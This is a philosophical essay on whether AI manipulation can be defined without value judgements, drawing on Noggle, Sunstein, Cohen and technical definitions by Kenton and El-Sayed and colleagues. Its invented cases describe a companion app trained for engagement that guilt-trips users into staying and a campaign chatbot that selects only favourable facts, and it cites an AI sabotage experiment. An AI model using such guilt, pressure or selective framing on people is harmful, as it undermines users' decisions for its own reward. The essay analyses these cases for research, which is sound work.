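# Can AI Manipulation Be Defined Without Taking Sides on What Counts as Legitimate Influence?

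## What manipulation is and what a neutral definition would be

In ordinary speech, manipulation means getting someone to think, feel or do something by means other than honest argument or force. People have accused salespeople, politicians, parents and spouses of it, and they now accuse AI systems too, because so many people turn to these systems for advice, news, shopping help and company. Developers who want to train a chatbot not to manipulate, and regulators who want to ban manipulation, need a test that separates it from acceptable influence. But people disagree about which influence is acceptable, and a test built on its writers' own view will seem arbitrary to anyone who doesn't share that view.

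### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which are easier to describe. Rational persuasion is influencing someone by offering honest reasons and evidence that they can assess. Coercion is influencing someone by removing acceptable options or threatening to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish the three by how they affect a person's power to make decisions. Persuasion appeals to that power openly, coercion reduces the person's options, and manipulation covertly subverts that power by exploiting weaknesses in how the person thinks or feels.

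In an example from medical ethics, a physician who wants a patient to take a drug makes it plain that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has neither convinced him that he needs it nor forced him to take it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this case in 1986 to argue that pressure that falls between persuasion and force is manipulation, according to Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026).

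The scale blurs at both ends. A friend who threatens to end the friendship unless you drop your plans has removed the option of keeping both, so the tactic might count as coercion. Yet it is commonly called emotional blackmail and appears on most lists of manipulative tactics. *Manipulation*, a 2025 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, ties coercion to the threat or use of force, then stretches it to cover an employer who will fire anyone unwilling to work on Saturdays. Deciding which of the remaining options are "acceptable" is a value judgement, so coercion is not a perfectly clean category either, though it is usually done openly.

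Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion than from coercion, because much ordinary influence neither offers reasons nor threatens anything. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives an impression that is poor evidence of what they will be like to work with. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing prices. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate gives the same information as one who quotes a 10% fatality rate, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. Defenders of nudges answer the charge of manipulation by pointing out that the surgeon has to phrase the statistic somehow. Noggle replies that passengers on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

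Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds that the word "manipulation" covers two different strategies. He borrows the philosopher Joel Rudinow's story of a man who is turned away by a psychiatric clinic. The man climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the admitting officer now has little choice but to admit him. Noggle calls the trick on the police psychological manipulation, since it changed what they believed, and the trick on the officer situational manipulation, since it changed only the officer's situation. The second label also fits gerrymandering. Worries about chatbots are mostly about psychological manipulation.

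Deception and manipulation overlap but are not the same. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something the deceiver takes to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. In one of Sunstein's examples, a seller truthfully tells a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs in ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The political theorist Robert Goodin made deception a condition of all manipulation, but Noggle offers counterexamples. A child who nags for an ice cream and teenagers who press a friend to conform deceive nobody. The "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 US presidential campaign showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Susser and colleagues also treat deception as a common tool of manipulation, not a requirement. This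 matters for AI because a model trained never to assert or imply a falsehood could still manipulate people through nagging, guilt and fear.

### Two questions and four criteria

Noggle divides the subject into two questions: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, makes much the same distinction between the meaning of the word and moral status. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, splits the evaluation question into what is wrong with manipulation and when it might still be justified.

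How someone defines manipulation limits what they can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then it is wrong to wear a suit to impress an interviewer, and so is every appeal to feeling made without an argument. Noggle expects few people to accept that. Those who reject it have to narrow the definition or allow that manipulation is not always wrong.

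Attempts to answer the identification question repeatedly use four criteria. The first is bypassing rational agency, which means working around a person's capacity to weigh reasons instead of engaging it. The second is exploiting biases, which are predictable errors in how people judge and decide. The third is hidden intent, which means the influencer conceals what they are after. The fourth is harm to interests, which means the influence tends to leave the person worse off. Noggle discusses harm mainly as an explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but the philosopher Anne Barnhill includes something close to it in her definition, which refers to influence that is typically not in the person's self-interest.

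These criteria have not produced agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. The relevant chapter therefore also covers persuasion that some people would consider neutral or even beneficial.

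Bengio and colleagues' table of estimates of models' "manipulation capabilities" includes a study of 2,190 people in which a three-turn conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that lasted at least two months. They mark this entry as arguably beneficial persuasion. Another entry is a sabotage experiment with 108 participants, in which an AI system raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. Figures like these measure how much a system influenced people, but not whether it did so through manipulation or good teaching. Bengio and colleagues conclude that anyone who monitors a model for manipulative output must first decide what counts as manipulative, and that measures to limit manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

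### Three senses of "neutral"

One way to end the dispute would be to define manipulation as wrongful, just as "murder" means wrongful killing. Such a moralised definition might be "wrongful influence other than coercion". People can't use it as a test unless they already know which influence is wrongful, and it has odd results. Noggle imagines an interrogator who uses a common manipulative tactic on a captured terrorist to learn where she has hidden a bomb. His action seems both manipulative and justified, but under the moralised definition it cannot be both.

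Most philosophers prefer to define manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. Sunstein does this in his book, but concedes that his definitions "embed something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong". So leaving the word "wrong" out of a definition does not show that the definition is neutral. Whether it is neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word for at least three different properties.

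The least demanding kind of neutrality is neutral wording, which means that the definition contains no moral words. Anyone can check this by reading it. Neutral application is more demanding, because it means that nobody has to make a disputed value judgement to decide whether a case falls under the definition. A definition has neutral verdicts if people with different values reach the same answer about the same case.

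If a definition can be applied neutrally, its verdicts should also be neutral, barring mistakes and disagreements about the facts. But neutral verdicts do not imply neutral application. A socialist and a libertarian may both call a fraudster's sob story manipulative, each relying on a value judgement the other would reject, and they could then disagree about the next case. Having people label examples can show whether they do in fact agree. Neutral wording guarantees neither neutral application nor neutral verdicts.

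*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) proposes that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition contains no moral terms. Sunstein explains that "sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection involved, not to whether the influence is justified, so police who bypass a kidnapper's deliberation may well be manipulating him even though they are right to do so. He also grants that the word is somewhat open-ended, which he considers appropriate.

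People can disagree about how much reflection is sufficient. One of Sunstein's own test cases is the frightening pictures that some governments have wanted on cigarette packets. Two people could agree on every measurable fact about these pictures, such as how long smokers look at them, how much fear they feel and how many quit. One finds the pictures manipulative because he thinks an adult who is deciding whether to smoke deserves a calm statement of the odds. The other thinks calm statements leave smokers as thoughtless as before, and that it takes a picture to make them reflect. No further measurement will settle this, because they disagree about how a person ought to make such a decision. The definition is worded neutrally, but applying it requires a disputed judgement.

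Sunstein came close to saying this in a footnote about food labels. A label that discloses genetically modified ingredients states a fact, but he wrote that opponents of compulsory labelling can still plausibly call it manipulative, on the grounds that it stirs up public concern for which there is no objective reason. Someone who thinks the concern is reasonable won't consider the label manipulative.

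Definitions like this one are norm-laden, meaning that they rely on some standard of good belief, emotion, reasoning or conduct. The standard need not be moral, but sometimes it plainly is. Noggle opens his encyclopedia entry with a list of ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, including making a person feel guilty for preferring her own plan. He then adds that if her plan is seriously immoral, the guilt trip may not be manipulative. On that view, we have to judge whether the plan is immoral before we can say whether the guilt trip is manipulative.

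A definition can easily be neutral in all three senses if it doesn't have to separate manipulation from other influence. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues have used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". People of any political or moral outlook could apply the word in that way with the same results, but they would have to apply it to a road sign that warns of deer. Developers and regulators want a definition that gives neutral verdicts without counting the road sign as manipulation, which is harder to find.

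### Five invented cases

Five invented cases make the problem more concrete.

1. A stop-smoking chatbot shows its users accurate but graphic pictures of diseased lungs. The users already know that smoking causes these diseases.
2. A shopping assistant tells a customer who is hesitating over a jacket that two are left. The stock count is correct.
3. A companion app, meaning a chatbot that people talk to for friendship or emotional support, responds to goodbyes with messages that make users feel guilty about leaving. Nobody at the company intended this. The system learned, from training that rewarded long conversations, that guilt keeps users talking.
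4. A campaign chatbot tells voters nothing but true facts, and selects the ones that favour its candidate.
5. An exercise coach guilt-trips a user for skipping workouts. The user asked for exactly this when signing up.

The stop-smoking chatbot is a difficult case for anyone who equates manipulation with non-rational influence. Its pictures add no information and appeal to emotion, but as Noggle notes of graphic portrayals of this kind, they are not obviously manipulative. There is also little sign of hidden intent, or of harm unless the distress itself counts. The shopping assistant's message is honest, which complicates that case. A customer who really wants the jacket would want to know that two are left, but the message also hurries people, and the retailer may have no other reason for displaying it.

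The companion app has no intent to hide, so if manipulation requires hidden intent, the app does not manipulate, even though its messages influence users as strongly as they would if a designer had planned them. Noggle raises the same puzzle about an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps those that increase engagement. He considers replies ranging from dropping the requirement of intent to denying that such a system manipulates anyone. The case is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues discuss companions that developers have optimised for engagement as one source of unintended manipulative effects. Here the criteria lead to different conclusions about the same messages, but whether they conflict as strictly as mathematical definitions of fairness do is a separate question.

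The campaign chatbot resembles one of Sunstein's test cases, an advertisement that quotes a candidate's opponent accurately but out of context, over terrifying music. Without the music and the misleading context, the advertisement would do roughly what every advocate does. Noggle mentions the worry that even purely informative influence might manipulate by selecting what to include. Whether a campaign chatbot does so seems to depend on what voters may fairly expect of it. Few people expect balance from a leaflet, but voters might well expect it from a chatbot that answers their questions one at a time, like a reference work.

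The exercise coach pressures the user and may make them feel far more guilt than a missed run warrants, but the user asked for this. Sunstein writes that some people can benefit a great deal from being manipulated, such as a smoker who desperately wants to quit. On that view, the coach manipulates the user, but there may be nothing wrong with it. Someone who thinks that consent rules out manipulation will describe the same messages as a service the user asked for. The user also made that request when signing up, and three months later may no longer want the messages.

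## The view that manipulation can be defined by facts alone

Two people who argue about the exercise coach may agree on everything it does and how well it works. Some philosophers think "manipulation" should describe only facts like these and leave open whether anyone has done wrong. People could then agree that the coach manipulates its user and still argue about whether it should.

### Facts before verdicts

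The philosopher Allen Wood argued for this in 2014. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that moral argument should identify "objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve, instead of relying on sentiment or on intuitions nobody has argued for. He thought words like "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation" would serve this purpose better if they referred to such facts. Suppose a critic accuses the companion app of manipulating its users. If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, the critic has stated a conclusion and still has to give a reason for it. If it means making people feel guilty so that they stay, the company can check its logs to see whether the charge is true, and if it is, the critic has given a reason the company has to answer.

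This is a good argument against defining manipulation as wrongful influence. But as Noggle points out, Wood was arguing only against definitions of that kind, and a definition that avoids his criticism can still depend on norms. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wood explains coercion and manipulation by their effect on the victim's freedom and rational capacities. People can disagree about what impairs a rational capacity, so his argument supports wording the definition neutrally but doesn't ensure that people can apply it neutrally.

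Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022) comes closer to this. He starts from seven cases, including a lobbying group whose leaflets look like utility bills, callers who falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed, and a voter who misreports her ranking of the candidates to get a result she prefers. Whitfield expects readers to disagree about which of these are legitimate, just as they disagree about examples of state coercion. People with opposed views on taxation can still agree that the state collects taxes by threatening penalties, and he thinks a concept of manipulation could allow the same kind of agreement.

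On his definition, manipulation is an intentional attempt to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what the influencer thinks they already want, using methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. To apply it, we need to know what the influencer believed, aimed at and hid, but not what the target ought to want. The definition works sensibly for the campaign chatbot, for example. A campaign that presents the chatbot as a neutral guide to the election is hiding its purpose, whereas one that puts the candidate's name on it hides very little.

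The definition works less well for open pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone doesn't hide that they want one. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but Noggle doubts that nagging and peer pressure require even that. The definition also leaves out the companion app unless someone can show that the app has intentions, which is itself difficult.

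Another way to avoid a disputed standard is to use the influencer's own standards. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed conditions for persuasion in a democracy that forbid persuaders from appealing to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. A politician who frightens voters with a danger he considers imaginary would break these conditions, and we could establish this without knowing how great the danger really is. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, likewise separate the conditions for manipulation from the criteria for judging its morality. This approach seems promising for politicians, but it requires an influencer that has its own views, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has any.

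### Operating a person like a machine

Psychologists have less need to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" for influence in general. They study how people affect one another's behaviour, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which influence is legitimate. Noggle accepts that a morally neutral term may suit such research better than one that condemns.

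Cohen's account is narrower than this but still very broad. He describes an ordinary morning in which you wake to an alarm clock you set ten minutes fast, brush your teeth with toothpaste whose white pigment cleans nothing, and tell your daughter that she will prove she is grown up if she dresses faster than you do. He counts all of this as manipulation. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, a later chapter of the same book, Cohen (2025) argues that we call influence manipulative when we see it as operating a person like a machine.

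No single feature makes us see influence as manipulation. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept with typical features, none of them necessary, and a case is closer to the prototype the more of them it has. His ten features include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lacking transparency, acting for the influencer's own sake, and influencing people in situations where they have little expectation of it. Cases shade gradually from clear manipulation into clear non-manipulation.

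Cohen also does not presume that manipulation is wrong. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no feature that makes manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He adds that manipulation is often good for us, because it works as a "social lubricant" that calms insecurities and helps people cooperate where arguments would fail or backfire. Someone who accepts this can call an influence manipulative without criticising it.

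But Cohen does not offer a test that people could apply by checking facts alone, and his criticism of an earlier definition explains why. The philosopher Moti Gorin had listed conditions that refer to the influencer's beliefs and motives, including one about offering good reasons from an ulterior motive. In Cohen's example, David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of useful contacts. This is a good reason for her to go, but David hopes that she will bring her friend. Cohen thinks David manipulated Dina if he approached her knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she asked for his advice. Gorin's definition does not indicate that it matters who started the conversation. People who apply it correctly must already have a sense of which motives matter.

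The same difficulty affects Cohen's own list. A survey could measure how far people expect influence from a leaflet or a chatbot, so that feature is factual in one sense. But expectations differ between groups and change over time. If users got used to companion apps sending them sulky messages when they leave, those messages would count as less manipulative by this criterion.

### Conditions for language models

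Developers need conditions that they can check against what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, made an early attempt, the year before ChatGPT appeared. They had adapted a definition of deception from biologists who study animal signals, where it is awkward to ask what the signaller intends, and they built their definition of manipulation on the same pattern. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, and if the response has at least one of these causes:

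- the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost for not doing what it said.

The requirement that the person registers something causes little trouble. The requirement of benefit replaces intent with something developers can check. They know what they trained the system to maximise, so they can ask whether the person's response raises its reward. A companion app that earns reward for long conversations benefits when a user stays out of guilt, whether or not the app intends anything. The requirement also separates manipulation from error. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that the objective function alone is often not enough, since a model may have learned manipulative language by imitating text from the internet.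 Their objection is a reason to examine all of the training, but it does not introduce a value judgement.

"Bypassed" is harder to define by facts alone, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as bypassing rational deliberation. Taken literally, the word fits subliminal messages and hypnosis as films portray them, but hardly any guilt trips, because people do think about whether to give in to guilt. A looser reading covers guilt trips but also the stop-smoking chatbot's pictures. Anyone who wants a reading in between has to say what part fear and guilt may properly play in deliberation.

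The word "faulty" implies a standard more openly. At least in simple cases, we can check a belief against the facts and call it faulty if it is false. But "mental state" also covers desires and emotions, and to call a smoker's terror faulty, we need some idea of how frightened a smoker ought to be. Some philosophers would ask instead whether the influencer considers the terror excessive, which is a factual question about the influencer. Kenton and colleagues can't easily do the same, because they designed their definition to work without attributing intentions to the system.

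Whether something counts as "pressure" can depend on a value judgment as well as on facts. Pressure makes a person worse off, but only in comparison with a baseline, the situation they would otherwise be in. For example, a tutoring program might keep the next lesson locked until the student finishes an exercise. This makes the student worse off if the baseline is open access to every lesson, but it offers a reward if the baseline is having no lesson at all. People will choose between these baselines partly by asking what the student is entitled to.

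Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it can cover a story that plays on emotions, a joke that briefly plants a false belief, and graphic warnings about smoking. They accept this because, from a security point of view, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it benefits the person. They also take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. Carroll and colleagues, however, describe the three causes on the list as "specific notions of harm". Researchers in the same field have thus read the same conditions both as a test for a behaviour and as an account of what is bad about it.

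### A taxonomy of mechanisms

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the more influential technical account. Later evaluations build on it, including a 2026 Google DeepMind study. It defines an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. The output must be likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

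El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which lies in what people come to believe or do, from process harm, which lies in how someone influenced them. Outcome harm varies greatly from person to person. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. They focus on process harm, partly because they consider it "less contestable" and see widespread agreement that the process of manipulation is harmful. If they are right, developers could avoid most arguments about what is good for people by looking only at how a system influences them.

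Whether this works depends on the verbs in the definition. If "exploiting" a bias only means using it, the surgeon exploits one whichever rate she quotes, so the word presumably means more than that. In a footnote on exploitation as a separate form of influence, El-Sayed and colleagues define it as "unjustly" taking advantage of someone's circumstances. If "exploiting" has that sense in the definition of manipulation too, people must agree about justice before they can apply the definition.

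Defenders of a purely factual definition could avoid moral terms. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not unjust by definition, and that exploiting a person means making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. But someone then has to decide what counts as a vulnerability. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining its equivalent, and the shopping assistant's message about the last two jackets may well work through that tendency. Some would call the tendency a weakness, while others would say that the customer cares about not missing out.

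"Misrepresenting" is easier to apply to a system that makes a false statement or pretends to be human than to the campaign chatbot, which says nothing false. The taxonomy includes cherry-picking, or leaving out relevant information, but voters disagree about which facts are relevant to their vote. We also need some idea of a better way to decide before we can say that influence degrades the "quality" of a decision. El-Sayed and colleagues write that rational thought "appropriately" takes in relevant emotional information, which leaves open how much emotion is appropriate.

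El-Sayed and colleagues sort the means of persuasion into six groups. They rate deception and "manipulative strategies" as having the highest risk of process harm and personalisation the lowest, with anthropomorphism (seeming human), trust and rapport, and changes to how choices are presented in between. Each group contains more specific features, many of which are easy to check without any theory of manipulation. For example, a developer can search transcripts for flattery, preset defaults or claims to be human.

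This list is probably the most useful thing a factual approach has produced, but it does not define manipulation. It includes politeness because politeness builds rapport, yet a chatbot can be polite without being manipulative. The features that more reliably indicate manipulation tend to require judgement. Scapegoating, for instance, means "unfairly" laying blame, and fearmongering includes exaggerating a danger, which people can't identify unless they know how serious the danger is.

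El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. They also say that their ranking of risks is not an exact science and that they want people to contest it. Even if process harm is less contestable than outcome harm, as they claim, people may still need some standard of good decision-making to identify it.

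### Counting all influence

Since the trouble comes from words like "faulty" and "exploit", one could define manipulation without them. Carroll and colleagues discuss two such definitions. Some researchers, including Evans and Kasirzadeh, have proposed a cautious approach that counts all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Zhu and colleagues, writing about recommender systems, equated manipulation with "any significant change in preference".

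These definitions require fewer value judgements than any of the others. If a recommender system changes what its users want to watch, researchers can measure the change without asking whether the new taste is better. They still have to decide how large a change must be to count as significant, but they could set a threshold in advance and apply it equally to everyone.

The objection is that the definitions cover far too much. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it never did so. If all intentional influence is manipulation, the system manipulates students whenever it successfully teaches them, even if they asked to be taught. The definition based on preference change would also count a student who comes to enjoy algebra as manipulated.

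Another problem with comparing people to how they were before they used a system is that people change anyway. A news recommender that keeps its readers informed will change their beliefs, but some readers would have changed their minds without it. Researchers could instead compare readers with how they would have developed without the recommender, but then they have to decide what would have replaced it. It could be a random selection, a chronological list, a competitor's recommender or nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues argue that a choice like this can involve hidden value judgments.

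The broad definitions may still be useful despite the maths tutor example. A developer might reasonably want to record every significant effect on users before deciding which ones are acceptable. But that record would measure influence, and calling it a measure of manipulation would only add a misleading suggestion of wrongdoing.

### Influence that crosses a boundary

In a comment on *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a forum post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, one reader suggested a way to define manipulation precisely without counting all influence. Manipulation would be influence that crosses a person's boundary without passing through the proper channels. The reader compared this to something stabbing through a bacterium's membrane instead of entering through the channels that let some substances in.

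The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. Anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The proposal builds on Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which describes the boundaries of living things as approximate blankets of this kind. Critch measures how much gets past the boundary, which he calls infiltration, by adding up a quantity like this over time:

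Mut((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

"Mut" stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. V is the person's inner state, A their actions, P their perceptions and E the environment, and the dashes mark the next moment. The quantity measures how much knowing the environment helps predict the person's next inner state and actions if their present inner state, actions and perceptions are already known. If it is zero, the environment has affected the person only through perception.

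The formula contains no moral terms, but it leaves out where a person's boundary lies, which matters most here. A guilt trip from the companion app reaches the user through the eyes, just as a weather forecast does. If the boundary consists of the senses, neither gets around it, and a chatbot can't manipulate anyone by sending text. The reader who made the proposal therefore extended the boundary to include how a person interprets what they perceive. But then we have to decide which ways of interpreting a message are proper channels and which are gaps in the boundary, and that is the old question of what bypasses rational deliberation.

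A reply in the same exchange made much the same point, that it is not trivial to define the membrane so that covert information gets around it while other information passes through. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that researchers might one day find the relevant blankets by causal discovery, working out from data what affects what. But knowing what affects a person would not show which of those influences the person ought to be able to refuse.

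### Where the dispute goes

Noggle's main objection to broad neutral definitions is that if we call every non-rational influence manipulation and then say that only some manipulation is wrong, we "merely move the problem without solving it", since we still need to know what makes the wrong kind wrong. A developer who learns that both the maths tutor and the companion app manipulate their users still doesn't know which to change. Deciding that requires a second test, which is likely to rely on whatever standard the definition avoided. "Manipulation" is also usually a criticism in ordinary speech, so a school that heard that its maths tutor manipulated children in every lesson would wrongly assume that the tutor was doing something bad.

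Those who favour a factual definition can accept most of this and reply that the dispute belongs in the second test. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people risk "arguing past each other" about ethics when they tacitly disagree about what the words mean. With a factual definition, the two sides in the stop-smoking case could first agree that the pictures work through fear and tell smokers nothing new. They could then argue about what they actually disagree on, which is whether it is acceptable to frighten smokers into quitting.

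This is a strong reply for researchers, who can measure influence and leave others to judge whether it is acceptable. It is less helpful to developers and regulators, who have to make that judgement themselves. On this view, though, they should present their decision as a judgement about acceptable influence and defend it as one, because the definition does not settle what is acceptable.

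## The view that any usable definition contains standards of good influence

Many philosophers think nobody can identify manipulation without judging which influence is acceptable, so they doubt that this judgement can be left to a second test. Their best argument is that the same method can manipulate one person and help another. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives several examples. Conditioning can be brainwashing or behaviour therapy. A vivid description of starving children can play on your emotions, or it can get you to take their suffering as seriously as you should. Mentioning a fact can mislead someone or remind them of something important.

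In each example, even a full description of the method leaves out the difference between the good case and the bad one. A definition that lists methods will therefore either count the therapist as a manipulator or fail to count the brainwasher as one. According to Noggle, the difference is whether the influencer is trying to move someone towards or away from how they ought to think, want and feel. If he is right, better drafting could not have removed the need for words like "faulty" and "exploit" in the factual definitions. Without those words, the definitions covered the maths tutor, because nothing else in them separated manipulation from teaching.

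### Ideals and mistakes

Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who operates another person's psychological levers. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from it. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. Desires should match what the person believes they have most reason to do, so tempting someone who is fasting is manipulative. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. For example, suppose Jill is worried that her employer will lay people off. If Jack reminds her of this while they discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully, he acts manipulatively even if he says nothing false.

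These ideals explain what lying, red herrings, temptation and sulking have in common. But Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and he doubts that there is an objective standard. He therefore uses the influencer's own ideals. Just as lying means asserting what you believe is false, manipulating means trying to lead someone away from what you consider ideal. This makes the definition easier to apply neutrally. To decide whether Jack manipulated Jill, we need to know what he thought was relevant, but we don't have to agree with him.

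The drawback of Noggle's definition is that sincere people never count as manipulators. A racist who stirs up racial fear because he thinks it justified is not manipulating anyone by this definition, although Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. Anne Barnhill discusses a real example in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. In 2018 Donald Trump's political team ran an advertisement that combined pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants with clips of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. If the people who made it believed that viewers ought to be afraid, it was not manipulative by Noggle's definition, though Barnhill notes that some would consider it a paradigm case of manipulation.

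Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. This handles the case of the sincere racist, but it requires us to decide how much fear of immigration is reasonable before we can say whether the advertisement manipulated anyone. We may have to use this standard for a chatbot, since it may not have any ideals of its own.

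In a 2025 book, Noggle defends the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Including akratic choices is meant to let the account cover pressure. A father who buys his son a phone after weeks of nagging, though he still thinks the boy is too young for one, has made an akratic choice.

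The standard for akratic choices comes from the person who makes them, so outsiders have less to argue about. But suppose another parent sensibly decides that peace at home is worth buying a phone. On this account, the same nagging did not manipulate her, because she made no mistake. People who think that nagging is manipulative even when it is sensible to give in will reject the account. Cohen objects instead that mistakes may not be bad in the right way, since people who discover they were manipulated often feel violated, and a mistake alone doesn't explain that.

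### Interests, reasons, restraint and justice

Barnhill's own 2014 definition adds a person's interests to the ideals. It says that manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or probably in the circumstances, against their self-interest. Suppose a coach tells a nervous runner that she looks stronger than she does. The coach gives her a false belief, but confidence before a race is usually good for a runner, so Barnhill's definition can excuse the coach, while Noggle's cannot. Opponents of paternalism will object to excusing influence because it benefits the person. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gives the example of a nudge that stops him from booking a transatlantic flight. The nudge serves his aim of living carbon-neutrally, but he still considers his resulting behaviour manipulated.

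Claudia Mills's 1995 account relies on a standard of good reasons. She wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. She thought a manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and a bad one may work better than a good one. Her account fits a salesman who invents a deadline, but Noggle points out that someone who sulks may not be offering reasons at all. People also disagree about which reasons are bad. Some families treat "Your grandmother would have wanted you to marry in church" as a serious reason, while others consider it emotional blackmail. Related accounts define manipulation by how well people respond to reasons, so they need a standard of rationality.

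Marcia Baron looks at the influencer's character instead. In 2003 she suggested that manipulativeness is a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. A manipulative person tries too hard to steer others, or does so in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is to hold back when one should step in, for example by letting a drunk friend drive home. Baron's account is a useful reminder that a chatbot can also influence people too little, but it needs a standard for how much steering is right. A mother who sees her adult son's choice of career as family business will set that standard differently from a son who sees it as his own. The account also counts too much as manipulation. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being told to stop, which is excessive but doesn't seem manipulative.

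Klenk's account relies on the most openly moral standard. He argues that for someone's behaviour to be manipulated, an injustice has to explain it in the right way. The content of a belief, in his view, can't be what makes it manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. Nor is it enough that an injustice was one of the causes. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar that contains little besides a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her love of playing is not manipulated, even though the kidnapping that led to it was unjust.

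Defining manipulation in terms of justice has a clear advantage for AI systems, because someone can suffer an injustice that nobody intended. If it is unjust to make lonely people feel guilty for ending a conversation, then users of a companion app that does this are manipulated, whether or not the app has intentions. But people with different politics disagree about what justice requires. A libertarian may hold that a shop owes its customers only the truth, while a socialist may think it also owes them time to decide calmly.

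Klenk's account is also nearly circular. He accepts that flirting and paternalistic advice are sometimes manipulative, and replies that they then involve some injustice, "however minor". But sometimes the injustice he has in mind is the manipulative conduct itself. We can't use injustice as a test for manipulation if we can only find it by first deciding that the conduct is manipulative.

### A word that describes and criticises

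The case for this view so far is that several attempted definitions have all ended up containing a standard of good influence. Someone might still find a definition that doesn't contain one, but two older ideas in philosophy suggest why this may be difficult.

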